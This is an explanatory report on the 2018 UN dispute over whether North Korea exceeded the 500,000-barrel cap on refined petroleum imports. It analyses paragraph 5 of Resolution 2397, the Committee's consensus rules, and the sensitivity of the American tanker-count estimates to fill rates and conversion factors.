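# The 2018 dispute over North Korea's breach of the UN cap on refined petroleum imports

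## What was the dispute about, and who took part in it?

United Nations sanctions limit North Korea's imports of refined petroleum products to 500,000 barrels a year. The Security Council set this cap in December 2017 in response to the country's nuclear and missile tests. In July 2018, the United States told the Council's sanctions committee that North Korea had already exceeded that year's cap with smuggled fuel. It asked the committee to announce the breach and have all further deliveries stopped, but Russia and China put the request on hold. The United States presented more evidence in September, which Russia also found insufficient, and the committee never declared a breach.

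### Why the Council turned to fuel

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718. Kile's *International non-proliferation sanctions against North Korea* lists it as the first of nine sanctions resolutions up to the end of 2017. Each followed a nuclear test or a long-range rocket or missile launch, and each passed unanimously, so China and Russia voted for all nine. The Council adopted them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace and lets the Council bind every member state.

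The early resolutions targeted weapons and the money and equipment behind them. In 2016 the Council moved on to the wider economy, restricting North Korea's exports of coal and iron in March and of copper, nickel, silver and zinc in November. It added lead and seafood in August 2017. These measures reduced what the country could earn abroad. Fuel was a different target, because North Korea has to import it and its army cannot move without it. A news story on BOE Report (2017) described it as "the oil the North needs to stay alive" and to run a military of a million men.

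On 3 September 2017, North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test, which outside observers thought was of a hydrogen bomb. The United States responded by proposing a complete oil embargo. China and Russia had long regarded such measures as ineffective and possibly destabilising, and according to Kile, Chinese officials reportedly feared unrest that could spill across their border. The United States dropped the embargo to win Chinese and Russian votes. On 11 September, the UN Security Council adopted a compromise, Resolution 2375, which kept crude oil supplies at their existing level and capped refined products for the first time. The text of the resolution, in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), allows 500,000 barrels of refined products for the last three months of 2017 and 2 million barrels a year from January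 2018. The Council also banned natural gas liquids, which North Korea might have used as a substitute.

Nobody outside the country knew very precisely how large a cut this was. The United States estimated North Korea's total oil imports at 8.5 million barrels a year, 4 million of crude and 4.5 million of refined products. BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017) noted that there were few official or consistent trade figures to compare with that estimate. Japan's ambassador told the Council to expect oil imports to fall by about 30 per cent, which matches the American numbers (from 8.5 million barrels to 6 million). The baseline for the limits was therefore an American estimate, though Russia and China accepted the limits.

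The annual ceiling of 2 million barrels set by the September resolution never took effect. North Korea launched a new type of long-range missile on 28 November, and on 22 December, ten days before the ceiling was due to start, the Council adopted Resolution 2397, which cut it by three quarters to 500,000 barrels. The new ceiling was 89 per cent below the 4.5 million barrels that the United States estimated for 2016, according to a fact sheet from the US mission to the UN, preserved as London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017).

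The vote was again unanimous, and the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, thanked the Chinese delegation for its work on the text. The Russian delegate voted in favour but objected to last-minute changes and complained that the drafters had not heeded some of his country's concerns, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). In 2018, then, the three governments disagreed about how to tell when North Korea had reached the cap, not about the cap itself.

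### The Committee, its Secretary and the Panel

The Council set the cap but left others to administer it. The main body is the 1718 Committee (the Committee), which the Council set up in 2006 under the resolution of that number. All 15 Council members sit on it, and it decides by consensus, according to the Security Council's own description. Any member can therefore block a decision by withholding its agreement, whereas only the five permanent members can veto a resolution in the Council. The Committee, on which North Korea has no seat, acts on reports of violations, grants exemptions, and puts ships, companies and people on the sanctions list.

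Governments that supply refined petroleum to North Korea must report the amounts to the Committee every 30 days, and the Committee publishes the totals by month and source country. The Committee Secretary, a UN official, has the narrower job of alerting all states when deliveries reach 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the cap. In the 95 per cent notice, which requires no vote, the Secretary also tells states that they must stop deliveries at once for the rest of the year.

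The Panel of Experts (the Panel) was responsible for investigations. The Council created it in 2009, and its mandate ran out in April 2024. At the start of 2019 it had eight members. The Panel wrote to governments and companies, tracked ships, inspected seized vessels and reported its findings first to the Committee and then to the Council. It could recommend action to the Committee, but it could not order a state to stop selling fuel or issue binding rulings.

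Governments would have had to carry out any halt to deliveries. The task would have fallen mainly to China, which supplied most of North Korea's energy, and to a lesser degree to Russia, which supplied some of its oil. Both had told the Committee that they were still selling refined products, which they were entitled to do below the cap. The United States wanted them to stop, but the Committee needed the agreement of all fifteen members, including China and Russia.

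### Barrels, tons and transfers at sea

The cap covers only refined products, such as petrol, diesel, kerosene and heavy fuel oil, which refineries make from crude oil. Crude, which is petroleum as it comes out of the ground, has a separate limit of 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons a year. The American request of July 2018 did not concern crude.

A barrel is a measure of volume, 42 US gallons or about 159 litres, while a metric ton is a weight of 1,000 kilograms. The number of barrels in a ton depends on the product, because a ton of petrol takes up more room than a ton of heavy fuel oil. The Council set the cap on refined products only in barrels, so anyone who has a figure in tons must choose a conversion rate to compare it with the cap. For crude, the Council gave the limit in both units, which implies about 7.6 barrels to the ton.

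In a ship-to-ship transfer, one vessel pumps its cargo into another at sea. Ordinary shipping uses the method too, but it suits smugglers because the buyer's tanker never has to enter the seller's port. The United States described the North Korean version in a paper reproduced in the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019). A North Korean tanker leaves its home port and meets a foreign "feeder vessel" on open water. It takes on fuel, sails back to a port such as Nampo on the west coast, and moors at a buoy connected to an underwater pipeline. The fuel runs through the pipeline to storage tanks on shore, and trains and lorries then carry it inland. Ships in this trade often switch off the transmitters that would show their position.

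Resolution 2375 had already obliged every state to keep its nationals and ships out of ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels. Fuel delivered this way was therefore illegal regardless of the year's total. It was also missing from the Committee's published figures, which covered only deliveries reported by supplying states, because nobody who takes part in a forbidden transfer reports it. The American complaint was about these unreported deliveries.

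### The events of 2018

The complaint came at an awkward moment for diplomacy. In June 2018 President Donald Trump had met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore, the first summit between the two countries. Kim agreed to work towards the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, in terms that were short on detail. China then proposed that the Council signal its willingness to adjust the sanctions. The United States blocked that statement, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Delay US Bid To Cut Off Oil To North Korea* (2018), a report from the agency AFP. The Trump administration's position was that sanctions would stay until denuclearisation was complete and verified. The exchanges over the cap followed within weeks:

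- On 6 July the United States informed the Panel that North Korean tankers had called at the country's ports at least 89 times between 1 January and 30 May. They had probably come to unload fuel from ship-to-ship transfers, it said, and by its estimate North Korea had breached the cap.
- On 12 July it took the matter to the Committee, a date that TASS's *Russia, China block US request for banning oil product deliveries* (2018) gives on the word of a diplomatic source. It wanted the Committee to tell all member states and the public that North Korea had exceeded the cap, and it called for an immediate end to sales.
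- On 19 July, shortly before the noon deadline for objections, Russia placed a hold on the request. A hold is a member's act of suspending a proposed decision. China quickly supported it, diplomats told the Associated Press.
- On 20 July Haley rejected the call for further evidence. "We don't need any more information," she said, in remarks that Katzeff Silberstein relayed on the blog North Korean Economy Watch.
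- On 30 July Russia asked the Panel to clarify the American projection. It added that, on the amounts reported to the Committee, North Korea had not officially reached the cap and states had no grounds to suspend deliveries.
- On 17 September the United States made a second submission to the Committee. It counted 59 more deliveries between 1 June and 18 August, which brought its total for the year to at least 148, and it attached satellite images.
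- On 21 September Russia replied that the American information was fragmentary and did not justify a complete halt. It wanted a full investigation by the Panel first.

It is unclear how much the summit influenced the hold. In the passages AFP quoted from their July replies, Russia and China asked for facts about the alleged transfers and did not mention the talks. But both governments had insisted throughout 2017 that tighter sanctions be accompanied by serious diplomacy, and China had just tried to get the Council to hint at sanctions relief. Either doubts about the American numbers or a wish to ease the pressure on North Korea would have led to the same hold. Washington had a bargaining interest in keeping fuel short while it negotiated, but this has no bearing on whether its tanker count was right.

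### Where the parties differed

The simplest disagreement was over what counts towards the cap. In July, Russia based its argument on declared deliveries, which were well below the cap and left North Korea entitled to import more. The United States held that fuel counts however it arrives, and that the undeclared deliveries by tanker were enough on their own to exceed the cap, which would have left North Korea entitled to no more.

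A state could accept the American method of counting and still question whether it proved a breach. The United States had seen tankers arrive in port and estimated their cargoes, but had not measured them. Haley thought this was ample evidence. Russia wanted additional information on "every single case", Reuters reported, and in September it dismissed the result of what it called American computer modelling. Both positions had some merit. Smugglers do not document their deliveries, so a demand for documents on each cargo may be impossible to meet. But the Committee was considering whether to cut off a country's lawful fuel supply based on estimates that could be wrong.

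The dispute was also about who could declare that the limit had been reached. The Secretary could stop deliveries without a vote, but counted only fuel reported to the Committee, and smuggled fuel went unreported. The Panel could investigate smuggling, but only the Committee could halt trade, and that required the consent of every member, including those that sold the fuel. The United States argued that its own finding was reason enough for all states to stop deliveries at once. Russia answered that the Panel had to reach its conclusions before the Committee could decide anything.

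## What did the cap require, and when did it take effect?

The cap took effect on 1 January 2018. The dispute that July was about when lawful trade has to end in a given year. Both sides based their arguments on paragraph 5 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017), a single sentence of more than 500 words. It contains a total ban, an exception with three conditions, and a system of warnings. The Council did not make clear which deliveries count toward the cap, or whether the ban applies only after a warning.

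### The ban and the exception

The text first requires all states to prohibit the supply, sale or transfer of any refined petroleum product to North Korea, directly or through intermediaries. The ban applies on their territory, to their nationals, and to their ships, aircraft, pipelines, rail lines and vehicles, wherever the fuel originated. North Korea itself "shall not procure such products".

The Council then allows some trade, stating that the ban "shall not apply" to refined products "in the aggregate amount of up to 500,000 barrels" in each calendar year. Paragraph 5 has no provision for carrying anything over, so a new allowance begins every January, even if North Korea exceeded the previous year's.

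The cap is thus an exception to a prohibition, and any delivery that falls outside the exception is banned. To fall within it, a delivery must meet three conditions as well as fitting under the ceiling:

- The supplying state must notify the Committee every 30 days of the amount and of all the parties to the transaction. It needs no permission in advance.
- The deal must not involve anyone associated with the nuclear or missile programmes or with other prohibited activities. This rules out people and companies on the sanctions list, those who act for them, and also "individuals or entities assisting in the evasion of sanctions".
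- The fuel must be exclusively for the "livelihood purposes" of North Koreans and unrelated to raising revenue for the weapons programmes or other prohibited activities.

The livelihood condition is the hardest to apply because paragraph 5 does not define "livelihood" and nobody is specifically assigned to check who uses the fuel once it is in the country. The European Union's version is stricter. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/849* (2016), as later amended, a national authority must approve each sale beforehand and determine that its purpose is exclusively humanitarian.

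The Committee can approve crude oil shipments above the limit, case by case, if they are for livelihood purposes, but the Council gave it no such power for refined products.

### The warnings and the published totals

The Secretary must issue notices when imports reach 375,000, 450,000 and 475,000 barrels. The first two are only warnings. In the third, issued at 95 per cent of the cap, the Secretary has to "inform" states that they must stop supplying refined petroleum.

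The notices supplement the public tally on the Committee's website, which the Committee must update as states' notifications arrive. The Council called on all states to review the website regularly "to comply with the annual limits" and told the Panel to monitor closely how states carried out the rule.

Takeuchi, a former member of the Panel, writes in *Smart Language* (2020) that states report to the Committee and that the notices are based on those reports. This works if suppliers report everything. The Council did not specify how to establish the total when some suppliers report nothing.

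### Do undeclared deliveries count?

The American request depended on counting unreported deliveries. The wording of the exception favours this view, since an "aggregate amount" is ordinarily the sum of everything delivered. The word "aggregate" was new in December; the corresponding clause of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017), adopted in September, said only "in the amount of". The instructions to the Secretary likewise refer to products "sold, supplied, or transferred to the DPRK", with no mention of whether anyone has reported them. The purpose of the rule also supports this view, since a limit on imports would achieve little if North Korea could smuggle in any quantity and still buy the full 500,000 barrels openly.

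Russia counted only what states had reported, so it held in July that North Korea was still below the cap. The best support for this position is how the Council set up the count. States' reports are the only regular source of figures that paragraph 5 provides. The Council also used the words "sold, supplied, or transferred" for the website's totals, which the Committee compiles from those reports. If the words mean reported amounts there, they could mean the same in the instructions to the Secretary.

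A second argument also supports Russia's conclusion, though it does not appear in the passages that the UN Panel of Experts quoted from Russia's letters. The exception covers 500,000 barrels of fuel that meets the three conditions. Smuggled fuel does not meet them, so one could say that it is illegal but does not count towards the 500,000 barrels. The United States came close to this reading in its September paper, where it summarised paragraph 5 as limiting imports to 500,000 barrels a year "if those transfers are" reported and meet the other conditions. But the same paper treated illicit cargoes as adding to North Korea's violation of the annual limit. The argument also has the odd consequence that North Korea could openly buy the same amount of fuel however much it smuggled.

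Many governments later endorsed the American method of counting. According to CBS News, a note by the Committee's chair in June 2019 described a new complaint in which the United States and its partners added illicit imports to reported ones to reach the "aggregate amount". The UN Panel of Experts (2019) counted 26 states that supported it, and 43 supported a similar complaint in July 2020. The Panel also treated smuggled fuel as relevant to the cap, describing the illegal transfers in its report of early 2019 as "flouting the caps". None of this binds the Council, and the states that signed the complaints were a minority of the UN's membership.

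On balance, the text seems to support the United States on what the cap limits, but Russia has the better case on what the Secretary can count without help. A Secretary who had only the monthly reports could not have issued a notice based on tanker sightings, which is presumably why the United States took its evidence to the Committee.

### Does the ban wait for a notice?

Paragraph 5 can be read to mean either that the ban applies again automatically once 500,000 barrels have entered North Korea, or that trade remains lawful until the Secretary sends the 95 per cent notice.

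Russia held the second view. It stated that without the notice, exports were "fully in line with the requirements of the 1718 sanctions regime". The quotation comes from *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council resolutions* (Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, 2020), a commentary by a Bonn professor of international law and a student researcher. They accuse Russia and China of using the lack of an agreed conversion rate to keep the notice from going out, but they agree that without it the export of refined products was not formally "prohibited".

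A practical argument for this reading is that no single supplier controls the total. Russia knows its own sales, but it has to wait for China's report to learn China's, and that report may come weeks after the deliveries. Without a public notice giving every supplier the same start date, a state could break the ban without knowing it had begun.

The wording is less favourable to the view that the duty to stop supplying begins only with the Secretary's notice. The Council exempted an amount "up to 500,000 barrels" and attached three conditions, none of which involves such a notice. It also told states to consult the website in order to comply with the limits, which would be of little use if they could ignore the totals until notified. The Secretary was instructed to "inform" states, a word normally used for telling people about a duty that already exists.

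When deliveries reach 475,000 barrels, the exception still allows another 25,000, so a duty to stop at that stage can only come from the notice. The notice can therefore end lawful trade early. But nothing in paragraph 5 extends the exception beyond 500,000 barrels if the notice is missing.

The European Union's rule fits the reading that the cap depends on the amount supplied. Member states may authorise sales only where the amount supplied to North Korea "does not exceed 500 000 barrels" in the year, and the Council of the EU did not mention a notice from the Secretary. This is modest evidence, because the EU could be stricter than the UN and, according to the Committee's website, only Russia and China had reported any sales.

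The disagreement over the notice mattered in 2018 only if undeclared deliveries counted. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña put Russia's and China's declared deliveries for the whole year at 41,458.715 tons. They give conversion factors ranging from 6.4 barrels per ton for residual fuel oil to 8.4 for petrol. Even if every ton had been petrol, the total would have been about 348,000 barrels, below the 375,000 at which the Secretary had to send the first warning.

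No UN body was likely to resolve either question. The Council governs the interpretation of its own resolutions, as Takeuchi explains, but it is unlikely to issue an official reading when its members disagree. The Committee has the same members. She traces many of the ambiguities in the North Korea resolutions to compromises made in negotiations. States also disagreed over the paragraph of Resolution 2397 on sending North Korean workers home. Twenty-eight states set out their reading in a letter circulated at the General Assembly, and Russia replied that they had misread the text. In Takeuchi's view, such disagreements allow North Korea to use states with narrower interpretations as a haven.

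### Were the tanker deliveries lawful?

Talmon and Dickmann-Peña argue that the absence of a notice gave leeway to illicit deliveries through ship-to-ship transfers as well as to declared sales, but the resolution's text contradicts them on the illicit deliveries.

An undeclared delivery is banned, even if it is the first of the year, because the supplying state has not notified the Committee, as the exception's first condition requires. It will often fail the second condition too, since people who arrange secret transfers are likely to be "assisting in the evasion of sanctions".

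The Council introduced the conditions, including notification, with the words "provided that", which makes them part of the exception itself. One could still object that notification is a formality, since the report comes up to 30 days after the delivery and it seems odd for a lawful sale to become unlawful later because an official forgot to report it. This objection might help a supplier who reports late, but not one who never intended to report.

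The Panel also challenged small shipments by law-abiding states. According to NK News, a specialist news site, it rejected South Korea's justification for sending just over 300 tons of petroleum products to the North in 2018, about 0.5% of the cap at the rates above.

Most of the tanker traffic also violated paragraph 11 of Resolution 2375, which bans ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels. The ban covers "any goods or items" going to or from the country, and the UN Security Council included no permitted quantity, exception or notification requirement.

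In 2018, the UN Panel of Experts asked two shipping companies about transfers to North Korean tankers. The manager of the *Shang Yuan Bao* replied that there had been "a big misunderstanding" and claimed the ship had been supplying drinking water through hoses normally used for petroleum. A Hong Kong company gave the same explanation for the *Xing Ming Yang 888*. The Panel reminded the Hong Kong company that all ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels were prohibited, so the explanation would have been no defence even if true.

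Paragraph 11 has a gap because it covers only vessels under the North Korean flag, although the United States described it in its September paper as also covering vessels that North Korea owns or operates. According to the Panel, the tanker *Wan Heng 11* met the Russian-flagged *Patriot* at sea on 10 April 2018 and was seen delivering cargo at Nampo five days later. Belize had removed the *Wan Heng 11* from its register in February, but the ship did not adopt a North Korean identity until June. The Panel called this a new technique because neither ship was under the North Korean flag at the time of the transfer. Paragraph 11 would not clearly apply to such a transfer, but paragraph 5 would if the cargo was refined fuel and nobody reported it.

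In paragraph 9 of Resolution 2397, adopted before the cap took effect, the UN Security Council noted "with great concern" that North Korea was "obtaining petroleum illegally through ship-to-ship transfers". On 30 March 2018 the Committee added 27 ships and 21 companies or other entities to its sanctions list, mainly for ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum. The Committee decides by consensus, so neither Russia nor China can have objected to the listings. The Secretary had not issued a 95 per cent notice by then.

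These listings do not show which paragraph the Committee thought the ships had broken. But in its report of early 2019, the Panel recommended listing four more ships for transferring petroleum "in violation of paragraph 5", while also saying it lacked definitive evidence of a breach of the cap. It evidently thought a transfer could violate paragraph 5 even if the year's total had not passed 500,000 barrels.

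### The duty to seize ships

Under paragraph 9, a state must seize, inspect and impound any vessel in its ports if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the vessel was involved in prohibited activities or carried prohibited items. It may, but need not, do the same in its territorial waters. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña argue that the duty to seize did not apply to ships delivering petroleum, because fuel exports were not formally prohibited without a notice.

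A tanker that has pumped fuel into a North Korean vessel at sea has breached the ban on ship-to-ship transfers in Resolution 2375. That breach is enough to trigger the port state's duty under paragraph 9, which covers activities prohibited under any of the North Korea resolutions. The port state makes the judgement itself and does not have to wait for the Committee or the Secretary. This reasoning does not apply to a ship carrying declared fuel in a year when the cap had not taken effect.

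The same standard of reasonable grounds applies to other duties. States must stop their companies from insuring such ships and must remove the ships from their registers. Panama removed the *Shang Yuan Bao* on 6 September 2018, after the Panel wrote to it about the ship. States must also seize any prohibited cargo they find during inspections. They can then destroy it, store it or send it to a third country.

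These powers are weakest at sea, where the transfers take place. On the high seas, Resolution 2375 only calls on states to inspect suspect ships with the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A flag state that refuses must order the ship to a suitable port for inspection. A North Korean tanker that shuttles between Nampo and open water never has to enter the port of a state willing to seize it. The foreign ships that supply it are more exposed to seizure because they have to load somewhere. Doubts about the law may well have contributed to the failure to seize these ships, as Talmon and Dickmann-Peña suggest, but the resolutions gave port states enough grounds to act.

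### What a declaration would have changed

If the tanker deliveries were unlawful from the first barrel, a declaration that North Korea had exceeded the cap would not have changed their legal status, though it could have put pressure on flag states and insurers. The declaration could have changed the legal status only of Russia and China's declared trade.

The American request was aimed at that trade. In July the United States faulted the two countries for continuing to sell refined products, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Confidential U.S. report accuses Pyongyang of violating sanctions with illegal oil imports*. It told the Panel that "These sales must be halted" because it estimated that North Korea had breached the quota. The status of the declared sales depended on the answers to the two legal questions. The table is based on the assumption that the American estimate of the tanker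 deliveries was correct.

| | The ban applies once 500,000 barrels are passed | The ban applies only after a 95 per cent notice |
|---|---|---|
| **All deliveries count** | Declared sales were already unlawful, and a declaration would have confirmed it | Declared sales were lawful, but a notice was overdue |
| **Only declared deliveries count** | Declared sales were lawful | Declared sales were lawful, and no notice was due |

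The United States relied on the top left cell, while Russia's statements put Russia in the bottom right. In three of the four cells, sellers could go on selling until they received a notice.

A halt in July would have stopped only a limited quantity of fuel. Declared deliveries for all of 2018 came to between about 265,000 and 348,000 barrels at the conversion factors above. The halt would have affected only the deliveries that Russia and China had not yet made, and it would have ended on 31 December, when the next year's allowance began.

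## How did the United States conclude that the cap had been exceeded?

American officials counted tankers arriving in North Korean ports, multiplied each one's listed capacity by an assumed fill level, and converted the tons into barrels. In July 2018 the lowest of their three totals was 506,529 barrels, 1.3 per cent over the cap, and small changes to the assumptions would have put it under the cap. By September they had counted so many arrivals that North Korea would have exceeded the cap even if its tankers had arrived about a fifth full.

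### The July calculation

The UN Panel of Experts reprinted the July table in its report of early 2019. For each of the 89 port calls, the table lists the port, the ship, the month of arrival and the ship's deadweight tonnage (the total weight it can carry). Three more columns give the tons delivered if the tanker was 33, 50 or 90 per cent laden, and no column records observed cargo.

In January, for example, the *An San 1* called at Nampo. Its deadweight is 3,003 tons, so at one third full it would have delivered 1,001 tons, or about 7,700 barrels. The United States made the same calculation for the other 88 calls and added up the results. It did not state its conversion rate in the table, but dividing total barrels by total tons gives 7.7 barrels per ton in all three columns. The calculation requires only multiplication and addition, although Russia later spoke of "computer modelling".

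The listed tonnages add up to the American totals. The rows for one third, half and 90 per cent in the table below are the American scenarios, and the other two rows apply different fill rates to the same ships.

| Fill rate | Tons | Barrels at 7.7 per ton | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 65,125 | 501,464 | 100.3% |
| One third | 65,783 | 506,529 | 101.3% |
| Half | 98,675 | 759,794 | 152% |
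| 90 per cent | 177,614 | 1,367,628 | 274% |
| 100 per cent | 197,349 | 1,519,587 | 304% |

The United States treated ships as "fully loaded at around 90 percent laden", according to its document as quoted in the Reuters text on Marine Link. This is reasonable, because deadweight includes a ship's own fuel, water and stores as well as its cargo. The figure of 1,367,628 barrels is therefore close to the most that these ships could have delivered. *North Korea likely did 89 illegal ship-to-ship transfers in 2018* (Katzeff Silberstein, 2018) cites an NK News report that called it an upper-end estimate. The figure is far less exact than it looks, since only the ships' tonnages were known to the nearest ton.

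The scenarios also imply different dates for the breach. If the tankers were 90 per cent full, North Korea passed 500,000 barrels in March. If they were half full, it did so in April, and if they were one third full, it did so only with the last one or two port calls in May.

The United States counted tanker arrivals in port, which news reports sometimes misdescribed. Twenty-three tankers made 89 port calls, eight of them by the small *Ji Song 6*, but The Wire's *North Korea Breached UN Sanctions Cap on Refined Petroleum* referred to 89 tankers. Euronews (2018) described the September count of 148 arrivals as ship-to-ship transfers, although a tanker could have taken on fuel from several ships before a single call.

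The 23 ships were nearly all of the relevant fleet. In a February 2018 advisory, OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, had counted 24 North Korean tankers capable of ship-to-ship transfers. The July table marks 14 of the 23 as already under sanctions, and these 14 made 67 of the calls. Their record makes it more plausible that they were smuggling again, but it is not evidence of what they carried on a given voyage.

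### How much room for error there was in July

The United States used the one-third scenario to argue that even poorly filled tankers would have taken North Korea past the cap by 30 May, not to estimate how full they really were. At one third full, the tankers would have only just exceeded the cap, since the total reaches 500,000 barrels at a fill rate of 32.9 per cent. At 30 per cent, the total would have been about 456,000 barrels. The United States did not explain in the table why it chose one third, and a sceptic could suspect that officials had picked the lowest simple fraction that still produced a breach.

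In this scenario, with each tanker one third full, the total exceeded the cap by 6,529 barrels. An average port call added about 5,700 barrels, so removing two of the 89 calls would have brought the total below the cap. Removing just one would have been enough if it was among the 29 calls made by tankers of 2,750 tons or more, each of which added over 7,000 barrels.

Rounding also affected the total. The column heading in July was "33% Laden", but the United States had divided the tonnages by three. In September it multiplied by 0.33 instead, as the UN Panel of Experts pointed out in a footnote. With the September formula, the July total drops to 501,464 barrels. Removing any one port call would then have brought the total below the cap, even a call by the smallest ship on the list, the 900-ton *Myong Ryu 1*.

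The conclusion was equally sensitive to the rate used to convert tons to barrels. At one third full, the tankers would have carried 65,783 tons. At 7.6 barrels per ton, that is about 500,000 barrels, the level of the cap. The slightly higher rate implied by the Council's limits on crude gives about 501,200 barrels, while a rate of 7.5 gives about 493,400, which is below the cap.

The right conversion rate depends on what the tankers were carrying, and the United States did not break its totals down by product. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña give 6.4 barrels per ton for residual fuel oil and 8.4 for petrol. Tankers carrying only residual fuel oil would have had to be about 40 per cent full to reach the cap. With only petrol, the figure falls to about 30 per cent, although petrol is so light that it may fill a ship's tanks before the ship reaches its weight limit. The Korea Times (2018) equated the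 cap with "about 60,000 tons", or 8.3 barrels per ton, which would put the one-third scenario nearly 10 per cent over. In July, the choice of conversion rate alone could therefore decide whether the lowest American scenario was a breach.

The United States could have shown a much larger margin over the cap by adding the declared deliveries. According to Marine Link, Russia and China had by then reported sales of about 14,000 tons, or about 108,000 barrels at the American conversion rate. Adding these to the one-third scenario gives about 614,000 barrels and lowers the fill rate needed to reach the cap from 33 to 26 per cent. The Committee could then have rejected 20 average tanker calls and still found a breach.

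This addition is correct only if none of the declared fuel travelled on the 89 voyages. If a North Korean tanker had loaded some of it openly in a Russian or Chinese port, the sum would include that fuel twice. The United States held that every delivery in its table was illicit, but the table alone does not rule out an overlap. Even if all the declared fuel had travelled on those voyages, the break-even rate would only return to 33 per cent.

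The higher scenarios left much more room for error. If the tankers were half full on average, 30 of the 89 calls could have been mistakes and the total would still have exceeded the cap. If they were 90 per cent full, 56 could have been. Both figures assume ships of average size. The United States also did not need to know how full each tanker was, because the differences between nearly empty and nearly full ships would largely have cancelled out over 89 calls. The danger was an error that affected most of the calls in the same direction, such as a misunderstanding of what these ships were doing.

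The July claim therefore depends on whether the share of the calls that were smuggled deliveries, multiplied by the average fill rate on those calls, exceeded 33 per cent, or 26 per cent with the declared deliveries included. It seems likely that it did, because a crew that meets a foreign ship in secret runs much the same risk for a small cargo as for a large one, and so has good reason to fill its tanks. However, the UN Panel of Experts reported that several transfers that summer involved "smaller, unknown vessels", which may not have had enough fuel to fill a tanker. The table makes a breach probable, but it is less conclusive than Haley suggested when she said that no more information was needed.

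### The September submission

By 17 September the American list had grown to 148 deliveries. It included 89 in the first 150 days of the year and 59 in the next 79, a higher daily rate. If the later deliveries were evenly spread, about 30 of them had taken place by 12 July, when the United States made its first request. The United States therefore probably had a stronger case that day than it presented, because its figures were six weeks old.

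The United States also used firmer wording in September. In July it had told the Committee of port calls "likely to deliver" illicit fuel, a phrase quoted by the South China Morning Post. In September it stated that all 148 calls "involved deliveries" of fuel from ship-to-ship transfers. It offered new pictures, but did not explain in the paper why it no longer described the earlier 89 as only likely deliveries.

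The September table again gave volumes for three scenarios, one of them with tankers 33 per cent full. In the paper's text, the United States gave a figure only for full tankers, which would have delivered "almost six times the allowable amount", or just under 3 million barrels. According to VOA (2018), Haley told the Security Council the same day that North Korea had obtained at least 800,000 barrels in eight months, 160 per cent of the cap, and that "in reality" the United States believed the country had obtained four times the cap.

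These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 148 tankers delivered 800,000 barrels when 33 per cent full, their total capacity was about 2.4 million barrels, or 4.8 times the cap. That is fairly close to the 2.5 million barrels that 148 calls would have delivered at the average per ship in the July figures. But if full tankers would have delivered almost 3 million barrels, the total at 33 per cent should have been nearly a million, and Haley's minimum was too low.

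The lower capacity seems more likely. In a later advisory, OFAC reported at least 263 deliveries in 2018, which would total 3.78 million barrels if every tanker was full. If the first 148 accounted for almost 3 million, the remaining 115 would have averaged about 7,000 barrels each, roughly the capacity of the smallest tanker in the July table. The United States may have meant different things by "fully laden" in the two documents, which would explain some of the discrepancy.

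The table below repeats the July test for each possible capacity, using 7.7 barrels per ton. The last column adds only the 14,000 tons that Russia and China had declared by July. Any later declarations would lower the break-even rate further.

| Basis for the capacity of 148 calls | Barrels if full | Barrels at 0.33 | Break-even fill rate | With 14,000 declared tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haley's minimum, taken as the 33 per cent scenario | 2.4 million | 800,000 | 21% | 16% |
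| Average ship in the July table | 2.5 million | 834,000 | 20% | 16% |
| "Almost six times" the cap, taken as 3 million | 3.0 million | 990,000 | 17% | 13% |

On any of these readings, the claim no longer depended on one or two ships. Using Haley's minimum and assuming the ships were 33 per cent full, the Committee could have rejected 55 average calls out of 148 and still found a breach. The conversion rate no longer mattered either, because it would have had to fall to 4.8 barrels per ton to bring 800,000 barrels down to the cap, and even residual fuel oil converts at 6.4.

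Haley's statement that North Korea had obtained four times the cap implies that the tankers were on average between two thirds and four fifths full, depending on which capacity figure is right. That may well be true, but unlike the argument that a breach had occurred, it rests on a judgement about how smugglers load their ships.

### What the pictures covered

The July submission included the list of port calls and "a few select photos", as a Reuters report on Marine Link put it. Washington had also released photographs of North Korean tankers taking on fuel at sea on eight occasions. The photographs were good evidence of smuggling, but they could not establish an annual total.

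The United States intended its September paper to "remove any remaining doubts". The version reproduced by the UN Panel of Experts has four images of the port of Nampo. One shows the port's two import terminals, with several tankers waiting at anchor. The other three each show a single tanker at an unloading buoy. The United States identified them as the *Mu Bong 1* on 16 June, the *Yu Jong 2* on 21 July and the *An San 1* on 17 August. In the paper's list of attachments, however, it called all three the *Mu Bong 1*, which was probably a clerical error.

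The United States added three "storyboards", sequences that follow a tanker from its home port to a meeting with a foreign ship and back again. They are the most complete evidence in either submission because they connect a particular delivery with a particular transfer:

- The *Myong Ryu 1* met the Panamanian-flagged *Shang Yuan Bao*.
- The *Paek Ma* met the same ship, on a date the Panel gives as 18 May.
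- The *Mu Bong 1* met the *Xing Ming Yang 888*, which flew the flag of Sierra Leone.

The images and storyboards document five or six separate deliveries, about 4 per cent of the 148. The count depends on whether the *Mu Bong 1* storyboard ends with the delivery photographed on 16 June. The United States said it had given the Committee ten images and storyboards. The September paper contains seven, so the other three presumably came with the July submission. Even if each of those three showed a further delivery, the total would be no more than nine, or 6 per cent.

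The three photographs of single tankers also came too late to support the original claim. They all date from after 30 May, so they are not evidence about the 89 calls in the July table. The *Paek Ma* storyboard is relevant to those calls, because the ship called at Nampo twice that month, and so is the *Wan Heng 11*'s meeting with the *Patriot* in April. Such cases make the general account credible, and it would be unreasonable to expect a photograph of every tanker. But the United States selected them, so they are not a fair sample for estimating how often a port call was a smuggled delivery.

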